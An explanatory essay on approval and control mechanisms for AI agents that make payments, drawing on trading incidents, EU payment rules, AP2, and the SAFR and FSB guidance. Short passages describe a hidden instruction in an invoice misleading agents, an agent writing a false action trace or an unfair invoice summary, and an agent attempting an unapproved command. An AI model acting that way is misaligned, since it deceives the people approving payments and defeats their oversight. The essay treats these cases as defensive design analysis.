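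Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and in 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The mistaken basket was 111 times that amount, and the FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire trade. The limit wouldn't have interfered with normal work, since $4 billion is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell. Citigroup added the limit in London 11 days after the incident.

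A hard limit still needs maintenance. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order was placed. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders. A hard limit also has to reject any order whose value it can't calculate. Otherwise, a missing price will disable the limit, as it disabled the warning.

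The two regulators fined Citigroup's London trading company £27.8 million and £33.9 million.

### Three reviewers who make the same mistake

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of wrong payments. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same wrong payment is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three approvers rely on the same misleading screen, the second and third will usually miss whatever the first misses, and the rate stays near 10%. The Revlon payment was close to this case because the second and third approvers shared the first person's belief about the software and didn't test it.

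Most real teams are probably somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of wrong payments that fool everybody, because of a shared screen, manual or assumption. On the rest, each reviewer independently misses a share *q*. Then

one reviewer misses: *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

all three miss: *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*³

Each reviewer's own miss rate is 10% throughout the table, and only the shared portion of it changes. The last column uses the earlier payment example, in which 2% of $48,000 payments are wrong and each review costs $20.

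| Wrong payments that fool everybody (*c*) | All three miss | Extra loss prevented by the second and third reviewers, per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | $95 |
| 1% | 1.1% | $86 |
| 5% | 5.0% | $48 |
| 10% | 10% | $0 |

The two extra reviews cost $40. They are clearly worthwhile if the reviewers are independent, barely worthwhile if half of their misses are shared, and a waste if all are shared. Adding more reviewers doesn't help much, because the combined miss rate can't fall below *c*. At *c* = 5%, a fourth reviewer would reduce it from 5.014% to 5.001%. The calculation assumes people look just as carefully when they know others will check, which seems optimistic.

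Giving reviewers different evidence lowers *c*. For the $48,000 invoice, one person could compare the amount with the purchase order while another compares the account number with the one the supplier gave when it first signed up. In the Citigroup trade, the person who made the error also caught it, by checking a different system that measured the firm's actual position.

A company can also estimate how much its reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving two reviewers the same 100 planted errors separately and counting the ones both miss. If each reviewer misses ten and their mistakes are independent, they should have about one miss in common. Eight in common would suggest a shared cause, which the missed items should help to identify.

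This does little to weaken maker-checker as a defence against theft, because a checker who shares the maker's misunderstanding of Flexcube can still refuse to help steal.

### Knight Capital: orders too fast to approve

Better reviewers could not have checked each order that Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent on 1 August 2012. Its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes, which led to over 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

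The cause was an incomplete software update. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function, unused since 2003, which divided a customer's order into smaller ones. The function had originally counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when the order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and did not retest the function. The update reused the setting that had once switched this function on, so when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it sent smaller orders for each of them without stopping.

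Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, senior staff could see a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to know it, and the screen's figures became inaccurate under heavy trading. Knight ended up with unintended positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. A working $2 million limit would have tripped almost at once, although it might also have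 interrupted legitimate business, since the account held other positions too.

The SEC criticised Knight for having no firm-wide limit that would automatically block further orders and no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. It also pointed out that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Citibank could have made the same kind of comparison between Revlon's money and its own. At Knight, the comparison would have shown that 212 orders had become millions, even to someone who didn't understand the fault.

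Human approval would have been useful at Knight when a technician installed the software, before any orders went out. Knight did not require a second technician to review the installation, and one who listed the software on all eight servers could have found the old code before the market opened. That review would have taken little work, whereas no number of people could have reviewed the orders that followed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule on brokers' direct access to markets.

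### When an agent writes both the payment and its explanation

The note to the third Revlon approver described what the maker intended, but the software did something else. An agent that both prepares a payment and writes the approver's summary makes this problem worse, because one misreading can put the same error in both. If a forged invoice contains a fraudster's account number, the agent may propose a payment to that account and correctly report that the number matches the invoice, which does nothing to protect the finance manager.

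The manager needs to see the instruction that will go to the bank, displayed by ordinary code, next to the account number in the company's supplier records. The agent's explanation can help the manager find the relevant documents, but it shouldn't count as a second check. The opinion of another agent that runs on the same model and reads the same invoice shouldn't count either, unless tests with planted errors show that the two agents make different mistakes.

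Separation of duties is also less effective against theft if both maker and checker are agents. Two employees would have to agree to steal, and each would risk losing their job or going to prison. With agents, a hidden instruction in the invoice could mislead both of them separately.

Hard limits work the same way whether a person or an agent enters the transaction, and they matter more for an agent that can act hundreds of times an hour. Knight's loss built up from many small orders, so a limit on each payment is not enough. The company also needs a limit on the total paid in a day, enforced by a system that the agent can't change, and a way to stop the agent without its cooperation.

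But size limits looked so effective at Citigroup because the errors were enormous. A limit can easily block a basket thousands of times too large without affecting normal trades. If an agent sends $48,000 to the wrong account, no sensible limit would stop it, because the amount is ordinary. The company depends on checking the payee to catch that error.

The mistake in the Revlon payment should be easier to prevent with software, because a program can fill in all three fields every time without relying on an employee to remember an odd rule in a manual. The trader's recovery is harder to reproduce, because the trader knew roughly what position the firm should have and recognised that the number on the risk screen was wrong. With an agent, the company has to record the expected result before the payment goes out, so that the daily check against the bank statement can catch a wrong payment as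 well as a repeated one.

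## Authorisations tied to one amount and one payee

An approval has to apply to a single payment with a fixed amount and payee, as European law already requires for many online payments. If the payment software records only that the finance manager approved the $48,000 invoice, it will pay whatever amount and account are in the request when the payment runs, even if the agent has since copied in a different account number or a colleague has edited the amount.

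### Dynamic linking

EU rules make banks and other payment providers confirm a customer's identity with at least two kinds of evidence: something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires this check to produce an authentication code that nobody can forge and that the provider accepts only once.

For online payments, Article 5 adds a requirement known as dynamic linking:

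- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The provider accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

If the manager approved $48,000 to Acme Tools in the bank's app and the agent then changed the payee, the bank would have to refuse the code. The bank must also protect the details on the screen from tampering.

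The European Commission (2018) did not require a particular technology and gave one-time passwords and digital signatures as examples. The European Banking Authority (EBA) confirms that a bank doesn't have to calculate the authentication code on the customer's device.

The rule is looser for batches, where one code can cover many payments but must be specific to the total and the payees. Read literally, the rule doesn't fix each payee's share. If the manager approves $48,000 for Acme and $2,000 for a cleaning company, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A company that lets an agent prepare batches should tie the approval to every line.

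Some payments are exempt. A payer can put a supplier on a list of trusted payees, and the bank may then skip the full check for later payments to that supplier. The article itself sets no limit on the amount. Businesses that use dedicated corporate payment systems can also be exempt, if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. The $48,000 payment might well go through such a system, so the company shouldn't assume that its bank applies dynamic linking.

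### One authorisation from start to finish

A company can build the same tie into its own payment service. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. For the invoice, the company's server could create this record when the manager opens the request:

```python
payment = {
    "approval_id": "APR-5531",
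    "invoice": "INV-1042",
    "supplier": "S-207",
    "account": "4471-9920",
    "currency": "USD",
    "cents": 4_800_000,
    "expires": "2026-10-08T12:00:00Z",
}
```

The server first puts the record into a canonical form, a single fixed way of writing it. Otherwise, two programs might write the same payment with the fields in a different order, and the records would appear to differ. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases made through agents, requires the canonical form defined in RFC 8785.

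The server then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the record that changes if anyone alters even one digit. When the manager approves, a device that the agent can't reach signs the hash with the manager's private key. Only that key can produce the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

The agent can carry the record and signature to the payment service, which makes its own checks before it contacts the bank:

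```python
def pay(payment, signature):
    digest = sha256(canonical(payment))
    manager_public_key.verify(digest, signature)  # were the details changed?
    require(now() < payment["expires"])           # is the approval too old?
    require(still_payable(payment))               # have the facts changed?
    approvals.claim(payment["approval_id"])       # was it already used?
    return bank.transfer(payment)
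```

The last line makes the payment using the details in the signed record. If the service checked the signature on that record but took the account number from a separate request, the signature would not prevent payment to a different account.

| What reaches the payment service | What happens |
|---|---|
| The signed record, at 9:05 | The service pays $48,000 |
| The record with another account number | The hash differs, so the signature check fails |
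| The record with the amount raised to $84,000 | The signature check fails |
| The signed record again, at 9:20 | The service refuses it because the approval ID has been used |
| An unused signed record, at 12:30 | The service refuses it because it has expired |

Claiming the approval ID prevents two servers from using the same approval, as in Khan's tests. The request to the bank still needs an idempotency key in case the service crashes after making the claim. As with LangGraph, the checks belong outside the agent, in a payment service that is the only route to the bank.

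### What the manager sees before signing

A signature is of little use if the signer saw something other than the record they signed. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes a general rule for agents, based on digital signatures and on the devices that hold cryptocurrency keys. Trusted software outside the agent intercepts the real action and displays it to the person. The display and the person's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't use to change the display or give the answer itself. The software then ties the approval to a hash of the exact action and refuses any other action under that approval. The agent's own description may appear, but only if it is labelled as untrusted.

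Weng built part of this design as a prototype for coding agents. In three tests, the agent tried to run a different command from the one a person had approved, and the prototype refused each time. Weng calls this a demonstration that the code works rather than an empirical finding. The prototype relies on every action passing through the trusted software and on a secure approval channel, but it implements neither.

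The larger tests measured whether the prototype could explain a command to the person approving it. Weng used a public catalogue of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary computer programs. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 and marked 792 as impossible to inspect, and in both cases the person would see an approval request. It let the other 133 (10%) through without asking for approval, because they all used programs on its list of trusted tools.

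A shorter list would let fewer harmful commands through but produce more approval requests. The existing list was already too short for everyday use. The prototype asked for approval on 95.9% of 28,798 examples of normal commands and marked 87% as impossible to inspect. A programmer who saw that many requests would probably stop reading them, as many users of Claude Code appear to have done.

Payments are much easier to display than computer commands, because the amount, currency and payee mean something to the person approving them. An account number means less, so the approval screen should also show whether the number has changed recently. Weng's rule guarantees only that the display is accurate, and Weng leaves whether people understand it to later research.

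### Approvals that go stale

An approved request can have a different effect by the time it runs, even if the request itself hasn't changed. Suppose an agent requests `pay_invoice("INV-1042")`, and the payment tool looks up the supplier's account number when it runs. If a manager approves the request at nine and somebody changes the account number in the supplier's record at ten, running the request at eleven sends the money to the new account.

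*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and measures it in four simulated settings. When the approval covered the tool, the session or the request's wording, 7.8% of the language models' 1,377 valid proposals (about 107) had a broader effect than the person had approved. The rate depends on how the researchers made the settings change, so it doesn't show how often this happens in companies. Tools that looked up details at the last moment created many more opportunities for the problem than tools that received exact values.

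The proposed remedy, EffectGuard, works out what an action would do without running it. It asks the person to approve that effect, then checks immediately before execution that the real effect is no broader than the approved one. None of the 1,377 proposals exceeded its approval under this method. Locking the approval to a snapshot of the data also prevented every unsafe action, but it blocked harmless ones too.

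EffectGuard's rule is more lenient than the EU's dynamic linking rule. If a credit note reduced the invoice from $48,000 to $45,000 after approval, EffectGuard would presumably allow the smaller payment, while dynamic linking would invalidate the code. The stricter rule seems better for a large invoice, because an unexpected change in the amount is worth checking and a second review costs about $20 in the earlier example.

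Circumstances can change after the payment details are fixed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a payment on invoice 4711 and then blocks the supplier. In the system the paper proposes, the block cancels the approval even though the amount and account are the same. Each approval also has a fixed identifier, so presenting it again doesn't authorise a second payment.

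The `still_payable` check in the code above would do this job. For the $48,000 invoice, it could confirm that:

- the invoice is still unpaid and nobody has disputed it
- the supplier isn't blocked
- the account number still matches the supplier's record
- the company's account has enough money.

A developer can include these conditions in the record that the person approves. UT Austin course slides give the example of an agent that publishes a makeup quiz. The approval specifies the student, the opening and closing times and a hash of the questions. It also requires that the quiz isn't already published and that nobody has attempted it.

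An approval should set a limit on the price instead of requiring an exact match. If a manager approves the sale of 1,000 shares overnight at "about $20", the price will almost certainly be different in the morning. The signed record should contain the lowest acceptable price, say $19.50, and the agent should have to ask again if the price falls below it.

The conditions for cancelling an approval should cover only facts that could have changed the manager's decision. A new telephone number in the supplier's record, for example, has no bearing on the payment and shouldn't cancel the approval. An expiry time gives some protection against changes that nobody thought to list.

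The expiry period should start when the manager approves, not when the agent asks, because a fifteen-hour wait for approval could otherwise use it up. The final check should run as close to the payment as possible, since a colleague could block the supplier between the check and the transfer. If the supplier's status and the approval claim are in the same database, one transaction can lock and check both. Similarly, an approval to restart the web shop's database should name that database, expire within minutes and apply only if the database is still out of connections.

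### The Agent Payments Protocol

The payment service above belongs to one company, but in an online purchase the shop, the card company and the buyer's agent may have no reason to trust one another. On 16 September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is designed to let them check what the buyer authorised. Google said more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

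The launch version of AP2 used "intent", "cart" and "payment" mandates, which are signed records of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular order, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Each can be "closed", for one exact order, or "open", for any order within certain limits.

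If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs the final order and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares closed mandates that refer to the order by its hash.
3. A "trusted surface", which must be ordinary software and not a language model, shows the purchase to the user and obtains the signatures.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other payment method, checks the Payment Mandate. The card network may check it too. If it is valid, the agent receives a payment credential.
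5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with its own order and passes the credential to its payment processor.
6. The processor checks that the credential is for this order, and the agent receives signed receipts.

If the user is away, the agent can't show them the final order. Suppose the user wants a pair of headphones for no more than $150 and expects the price to fall overnight. The user approves open mandates containing that limit and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable pair, it signs the closed mandates itself.

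| | User present | User away |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact order and payment | Limits, such as a maximum price |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The user, through the trusted surface | The agent |
| What the merchant checks | The signature, and that the order is its own | The same, and that the order is within the limits |
| What the credential provider and network check | The Payment Mandate | The same, and that the payment is within the limits |

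In both modes, AP2 also lets verifiers rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential held by the user. This is convenient, but a merchant that does so must trust that the provider obtained the user's consent properly.

Reuse is a greater concern when the user is away. Many different pairs of headphones would fit within the $150 limit, but the user wants only one. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, and it recommends the shortest practical expiry. But the rule on reuse depends on the agent following it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. A careful credential provider would keep its own record of the open mandates it has accepted and refuse a second purchase under the same one.

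AP2 is still at version 0.2. The 25 August 2026 version of UCP includes AP2's mandates as an optional extension, which applies only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. This shows that developers are maintaining AP2, but not how many purchases use it.

### EU law when the user is away

According to the law firm Ashurst, EU and UK law will require strong authentication when an agent initiates a payment for somebody or sets up an authorisation for a merchant to collect later payments. This is straightforward when the user is present. But if the user is away, a signed limit of $150 doesn't specify the exact amount, and the user may not know which shop will receive the money. Read literally, Article 5 doesn't accept such a limit in place of the exact details. The payment would need an exemption, another legal basis or a message asking the user to approve the final order.

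Osborne Clarke, another law firm, thinks European law permits payments by agents in principle and that the difficulty is in implementing them. It says regulators may eventually issue guidance specifically for agents. Ashurst says it is unclear who is liable if an agent exceeds or misunderstands its instructions.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is unlikely to settle this soon. The Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so in late 2028 at the earliest.

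The law firm Arthur Cox says the regulation clarifies when providers must apply strong authentication and how they should treat payments that merchants initiate. The summary in The Paypers mentions no special rule for AI agents. The technical standards that accompany the new laws should add more detail. Most of these standards are due 12 to 18 months after the laws enter into force, according to PwC Legal (2026). For now, the 2018 rules on dynamic linking still apply.

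### A valid approval of a bad payment

If the manager approves a forged invoice, every check in the payment service can pass and the money will go to the fraudster as approved. Checking the payee's name against the account number can catch some of these payments, but a match doesn't show that the company owes the money. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, and the new regulation would extend it to all credit transfers, The Paypers reports.

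The new EU refund right wouldn't help the company either. It protects consumers when a fraudster impersonates their payment provider, whereas here the fraudster impersonated a supplier.

The signature also doesn't show whether the agent described the invoice fairly to the manager. If the agent wrote that the goods had arrived when only half of them had, the amount and payee would still be correct. The company can add hashes of the invoice and delivery note to the signed record. An auditor could then tell which documents the approval covered, but not whether the manager read them.

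A valid signature on each payment also does not show that the payments are acceptable together. An agent could get approval for twenty payments of $2,400 to the same supplier, each of which might look too small to question, even though they total $48,000. EU law limits this risk in its exemption for small online payments, which lets a payment of up to €30 skip strong authentication only while a running total stays within €100 or a running count stays within five.

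Alongside its daily limit on all payments, a company can keep a running total for each supplier in the same database as the approval claims. If the payment service checks and updates that total in the same transaction that claims the approval, two simultaneous payments can't both use the last of the allowance.

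## Singapore's SAFR framework and the FSB guidance on when agents must ask

A signed approval helps a company make exactly the payment its manager approved, but someone still has to decide which payments need approval. Banks received two sets of advice on this in 2026. On 3 July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, and a group of banks and technology firms published a white paper on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). On 15 October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final guidance on AI, including when an agent should ask for approval.

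Neither document is binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR isn't regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or a prediction of what later guidance will require.

### A checkpoint before every action

SAFR covers agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, summarises the problem the white paper sets out to solve. Banks test a model before they deploy it and audit its results later, but nobody checks an action at the moment the agent takes it. When a system does refer an action to a person, it often just sends an email or puts a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline and no audit record. (Boksic was writing for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring traffic between programs, so the article's case for more monitoring deserves some caution.)

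SAFR puts a checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution. The proposal arrives in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components then handle it, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*:

1. **Agent identity** matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other check.
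2. **The controls repository** holds the institution's rules, which can come from the law, company policy, the terms of a product or a customer's instructions.
3. **The disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
4. **The audit log** records every decision in a form that reveals tampering and allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

The examples in this table are invented:

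| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A $180 telephone bill |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A $900 bill from a regular supplier, twice the usual amount |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | The $48,000 invoice |
| Deny | The system refuses the action | A payment to a blocked supplier |

"Observe" flags an action but lets it proceed, so a payment still leaves the bank. The name can make this sound more cautious than it is. It suits actions that somebody can reverse after seeing the flag, such as marking an invoice "matched". Escalation is safer for a large payment with an odd feature.

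### The $48,000 invoice under SAFR

SAFR leaves each institution to set its own rules. Suppose the company lets its agent pay matched invoices from approved suppliers but requires a person to approve any payment over $10,000. When the agent proposes to pay the $48,000 invoice, the system confirms the agent's identity, and the disposition engine escalates the payment to the finance manager.

Boksic quotes the fields that the white paper requires in the audit log. For this invoice, they might contain:

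| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Envelope as the agent submitted it | Pay $48,000 to supplier S-207, account 4471-9920, for INV-1042. The amount matches the purchase order and the delivery note |
| Mandate | May pay matched invoices from approved suppliers |
| Rules applied | Supplier approved; daily total within its limit; a person must approve payments over $10,000 |
| Outcome | Escalate |
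| Basis for the outcome | $48,000 is more than $10,000 |
| Time taken at each stage | Identity, 5 milliseconds; rules, 40 milliseconds |

These fields explain why the payment went to a manager, but an auditor would also need to know what happened next. The company should add:

- the manager's verified identity, answer and time of answer
- a hash of the exact payment the manager approved
- identifiers for the run, the checkpoint and the branch
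- the idempotency key and the bank's confirmation.

The branch identifier and the bank's confirmation would let the auditor spot a payment repeated after a restore.

SAFR's own treasury use case, as Rajah & Tann Asia describe it, instead emphasizes reducing manual work by letting agents carry out routine transactions within preset limits. If the company raised its limit to $50,000, the disposition engine would choose "auto-execute" for the $48,000 invoice and no manager would see the payment. Either limit would comply with SAFR, because the framework specifies where the check takes place and what the log contains but lets the institution decide how much an agent can spend alone.

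### Checking the agent's account of itself

The envelope includes an "action trace" listing the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it made. If the agent writes this trace itself, the trace can be wrong. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could make an agent produce a false trace with no internal contradictions. For example, a hidden instruction in an invoice might lead the agent to report that it had checked the supplier's account number when it hadn't.

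This risk depends partly on how the institution installs SAFR, and Fintech News Singapore describes two methods. With native integration, the agent produces the record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that the agent sends to other systems. The gateway provides better evidence of what the agent is about to do because it handles the real request, but a request to pay $48,000 doesn't show why the agent thinks the company owes the money.

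A bank could use both methods and compare the results. If the envelope names account 4471-9920 and the intercepted request names another account, the gateway should refuse the payment. Boksic also recommends an independent record of the traffic. Treblle sells this kind of product, but the recommendation is sound because the white paper itself requires a log that is independent of anyone with an interest in how people later describe events.

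SAFR separates generic controls, such as spending limits, from controls specific to AI, such as a check on the quality of the agent's evidence. Generic controls give the same result every time, while the AI-specific ones often give only a probability. For payments, it seems wise to let a doubtful evidence score stop or escalate an action but never to let a good score override a spending limit.

### Choosing which payments need approval

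The disposition engine considers five factors: whether anyone can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. An institution still has to combine them, and an average would be a poor way to do it. Suppose a company scores each factor from 0 to 10:

| | $48,000 to a regular supplier | $900 to an account number changed yesterday |
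|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of reversal | 9 | 9 |
| Amount | 5 | 1 |
| Effect on customers | 0 | 0 |
| Regulatory sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | 1 | 10 |
| **Average** | **3** | **4** |

If the company asked for approval only at an average of 5 or more, both payments would go ahead automatically, because the zeros pull the average down despite the high scores. But requiring approval for any single high score would send every payment for review, because all of them are hard to reverse. A better rule would escalate an irreversible payment if it is also large or unusual.

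"Large" can depend on the risk too. Under the earlier formula for when to ask, and ignoring the small amount of interest lost while a payment waits, a review is worth its cost when the payment is larger than

*r* / (*p* × *d*)

where *r* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *p* is the chance that the payment is wrong and *d* is the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong one. With *r* at $20 and *d* at 60%, as in the earlier payment example, the limits would be:

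| Kind of payment | Chance that it is wrong (invented) | Ask for approval above |
|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier, same account number as before | 0.2% | $16,667 |
| Average payment | 2% | $1,667 |
| Account number changed this month | 10% | $333 |

One limit for all payments would therefore be too strict for the first group or too loose for the third. The limits also depend on the reviewer. If *d* fell from 60% to 15% because the manager had stopped reading carefully, every limit in the table would quadruple, since reviews that rarely catch anything are worth their cost only on larger payments.

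People can also evade a published limit by staying just below it. A fraudster who learns that the company reviews payments over $10,000 can send a forged invoice for $9,900. The company can respond by sending the manager a random sample of smaller payments, perhaps one in twenty. The sample would discourage some fraud and, more usefully, help the company estimate *p* from its own payments.

### What the FSB changed between June and October

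TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB's June draft called for boundaries on what agents can do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. The draft also suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The final version tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It also describes more intensive human oversight as critical for higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, says the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, how independently the system acts, how complex it is and how well people can explain its behaviour.

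That improves on a simple payment limit, because a recent change of account number can be a much better reason to ask than the amount.

The FSB also replaced the "synthetic employees" comparison with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison was somewhat useful, since employees also have job descriptions, limited access and supervisors. But many controls on staff, including maker-checker, rely partly on people fearing dismissal or understanding what their employer would obviously not want.

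PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's point that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Approval triggers should therefore cover changes to the agent as well as individual payments. If a developer connects the payment agent to the accounts database, the bank should review the agent's limits again before the agent uses the connection.

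The final guidance is firmer about agents than the draft, which the FSB attributes to feedback on the draft, growing interest in agents among financial institutions, and the distinct risks of agents. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) was among those that responded to the draft, submitting its comments in July. The final guidance still lets each institution choose its own triggers, so a bank could set its limit at $10,000 or $10 million and claim to have followed the guidance.

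The guidance has no legal force of its own. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), carries a notice that the board's activities are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. Orrick (2026) adds that the FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) still expects them to influence national supervisors, who have legal powers over banks. A bank with no triggers could find their absence hard to defend after a loss.

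### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include assessing an individual's creditworthiness, except in systems for detecting fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance. The duties would therefore normally apply to an agent that decides on personal loans, but not to one that pays a company's suppliers.

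Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For credit and insurance, the article doesn't list the fields each entry must contain, so SAFR's voluntary list is more specific than the law.

Article 14 requires the system's design to let people oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every credit decision. The Act does require two people to confirm certain uses of remote biometric identification, which suggests that the lack of a similar rule for credit decisions was deliberate.

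These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance.

| | SAFR | FSB guidance | EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | None | Binding from 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance |
| When a person must approve | When the institution's rules lead to "escalate" | When the institution's risk-based triggers apply | No general rule for each action |
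| Records | The proposal, mandate, rules, outcome, basis and timings | Documentation of how the institution uses AI | Automatic logs of events |
| Does it cover the $48,000 invoice? | Yes, if the company adopts it | Yes, if a financial institution's agent makes the payment | No |

### Should banks require approval for more actions?

The best argument for a wide approval requirement is that some losses are permanent and institutions don't know in advance how often their agents will cause them. The limits calculated above depend on *p*, which a bank can only guess when it first deploys an agent. Asking too often for the first few months takes some staff time, but guessing *p* wrongly could cost $48,000 on a single invoice. The FSB also warned in its draft that agents can stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. An approval point lets staff intervene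 in time because the agent stops before it acts.

Supporters also argue that approval makes somebody accountable. This is true only if the manager has the time and information to refuse. If a manager has to approve 300 payments before lunch, the bank can log who approved them and blame that person, but it gets little protection.

The case against is partly about cost. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a month, of which 100 are large, averaging $30,000, and 900 are small, averaging $1,000. In each group, 2% are wrong. A careful review costs $20 and catches 60% of wrong payments, while a hurried one costs $5 and catches 20%. These figures are again invented:

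| What the manager reviews | Loss prevented | Cost of reviews | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, carefully | $46,800 | $20,000 | $26,800 |
| All 1,000, in a hurry | $15,600 | $5,000 | $10,600 |
| The 100 large ones, carefully | $36,000 | $2,000 | $34,000 |
| The 100 large ones, in a hurry | $12,000 | $500 | $11,500 |

Reviewing the 900 small payments carefully costs $18,000 and prevents only $10,800 in losses. If the extra work also makes the manager hurry, the company does much worse, because the manager no longer reviews the large payments carefully.

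The case for fewer reviews is weaker if people don't become more careful when they have less to review. In Yan's study of people supervising a simulated agent, fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. If the manager is hurried in both cases, reviewing only the large payments has a net benefit just $900 higher than reviewing everything, and a bank that mainly wants to avoid losses might reasonably prefer to review everything. The better choice therefore depends on what share of errors the bank's own reviewers catch, which the bank can measure by planting errors.

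A supplier's invoice can usually wait until the next day for approval, but an agent that moves money between accounts to meet a payment deadline may not have fifteen hours. For those transfers, a bank would do better to set a hard limit and let the agent work within it. PYMNTS also quotes the FSB's warning that institutions face risks from not adopting AI, including a weaker ability to detect cyber threats. A rule that made agents too slow to use would expose institutions to the same risks.

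On balance, the narrower rule looks better for routine payments if hard limits cover the payments nobody reviews. For a new agent, a bank should require approval widely at first and set a date to reconsider. Otherwise, a temporary precaution can last for years after the manager has stopped reading the requests.

### Use by banks, and evidence of fewer losses

TechCentral cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial sector respondents reported active adoption of AI agents, including 29% who were running pilots and 23% who had gone further. The survey figures don't show how many of these agents can move money, or how often they have to ask for approval first.

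SAFR's use cases suggest which tasks firms are willing to hand to agents. They include routine payments, reviewing documents in wealth management and drafting material for clients. The agents work on narrow tasks or within approved content, and the drafts are for staff to use. Fintech News Singapore names Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC, Bank of Singapore and Manulife among the firms that supplied examples. The examples show that firms have found uses for the framework, but they come from companies with an interest in presenting it well, and they don't measure losses.

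There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules reduces losses. The FSB published its final guidance too recently to have had a measurable effect, and the EU duties on credit and insurance have not begun to apply. Evidence about the underlying controls is better. The FCA, for instance, concluded that a hard limit would have stopped Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion basket. But that finding supports a particular limit in one system, and a bank could follow the FSB's guidance without adopting such a limit.

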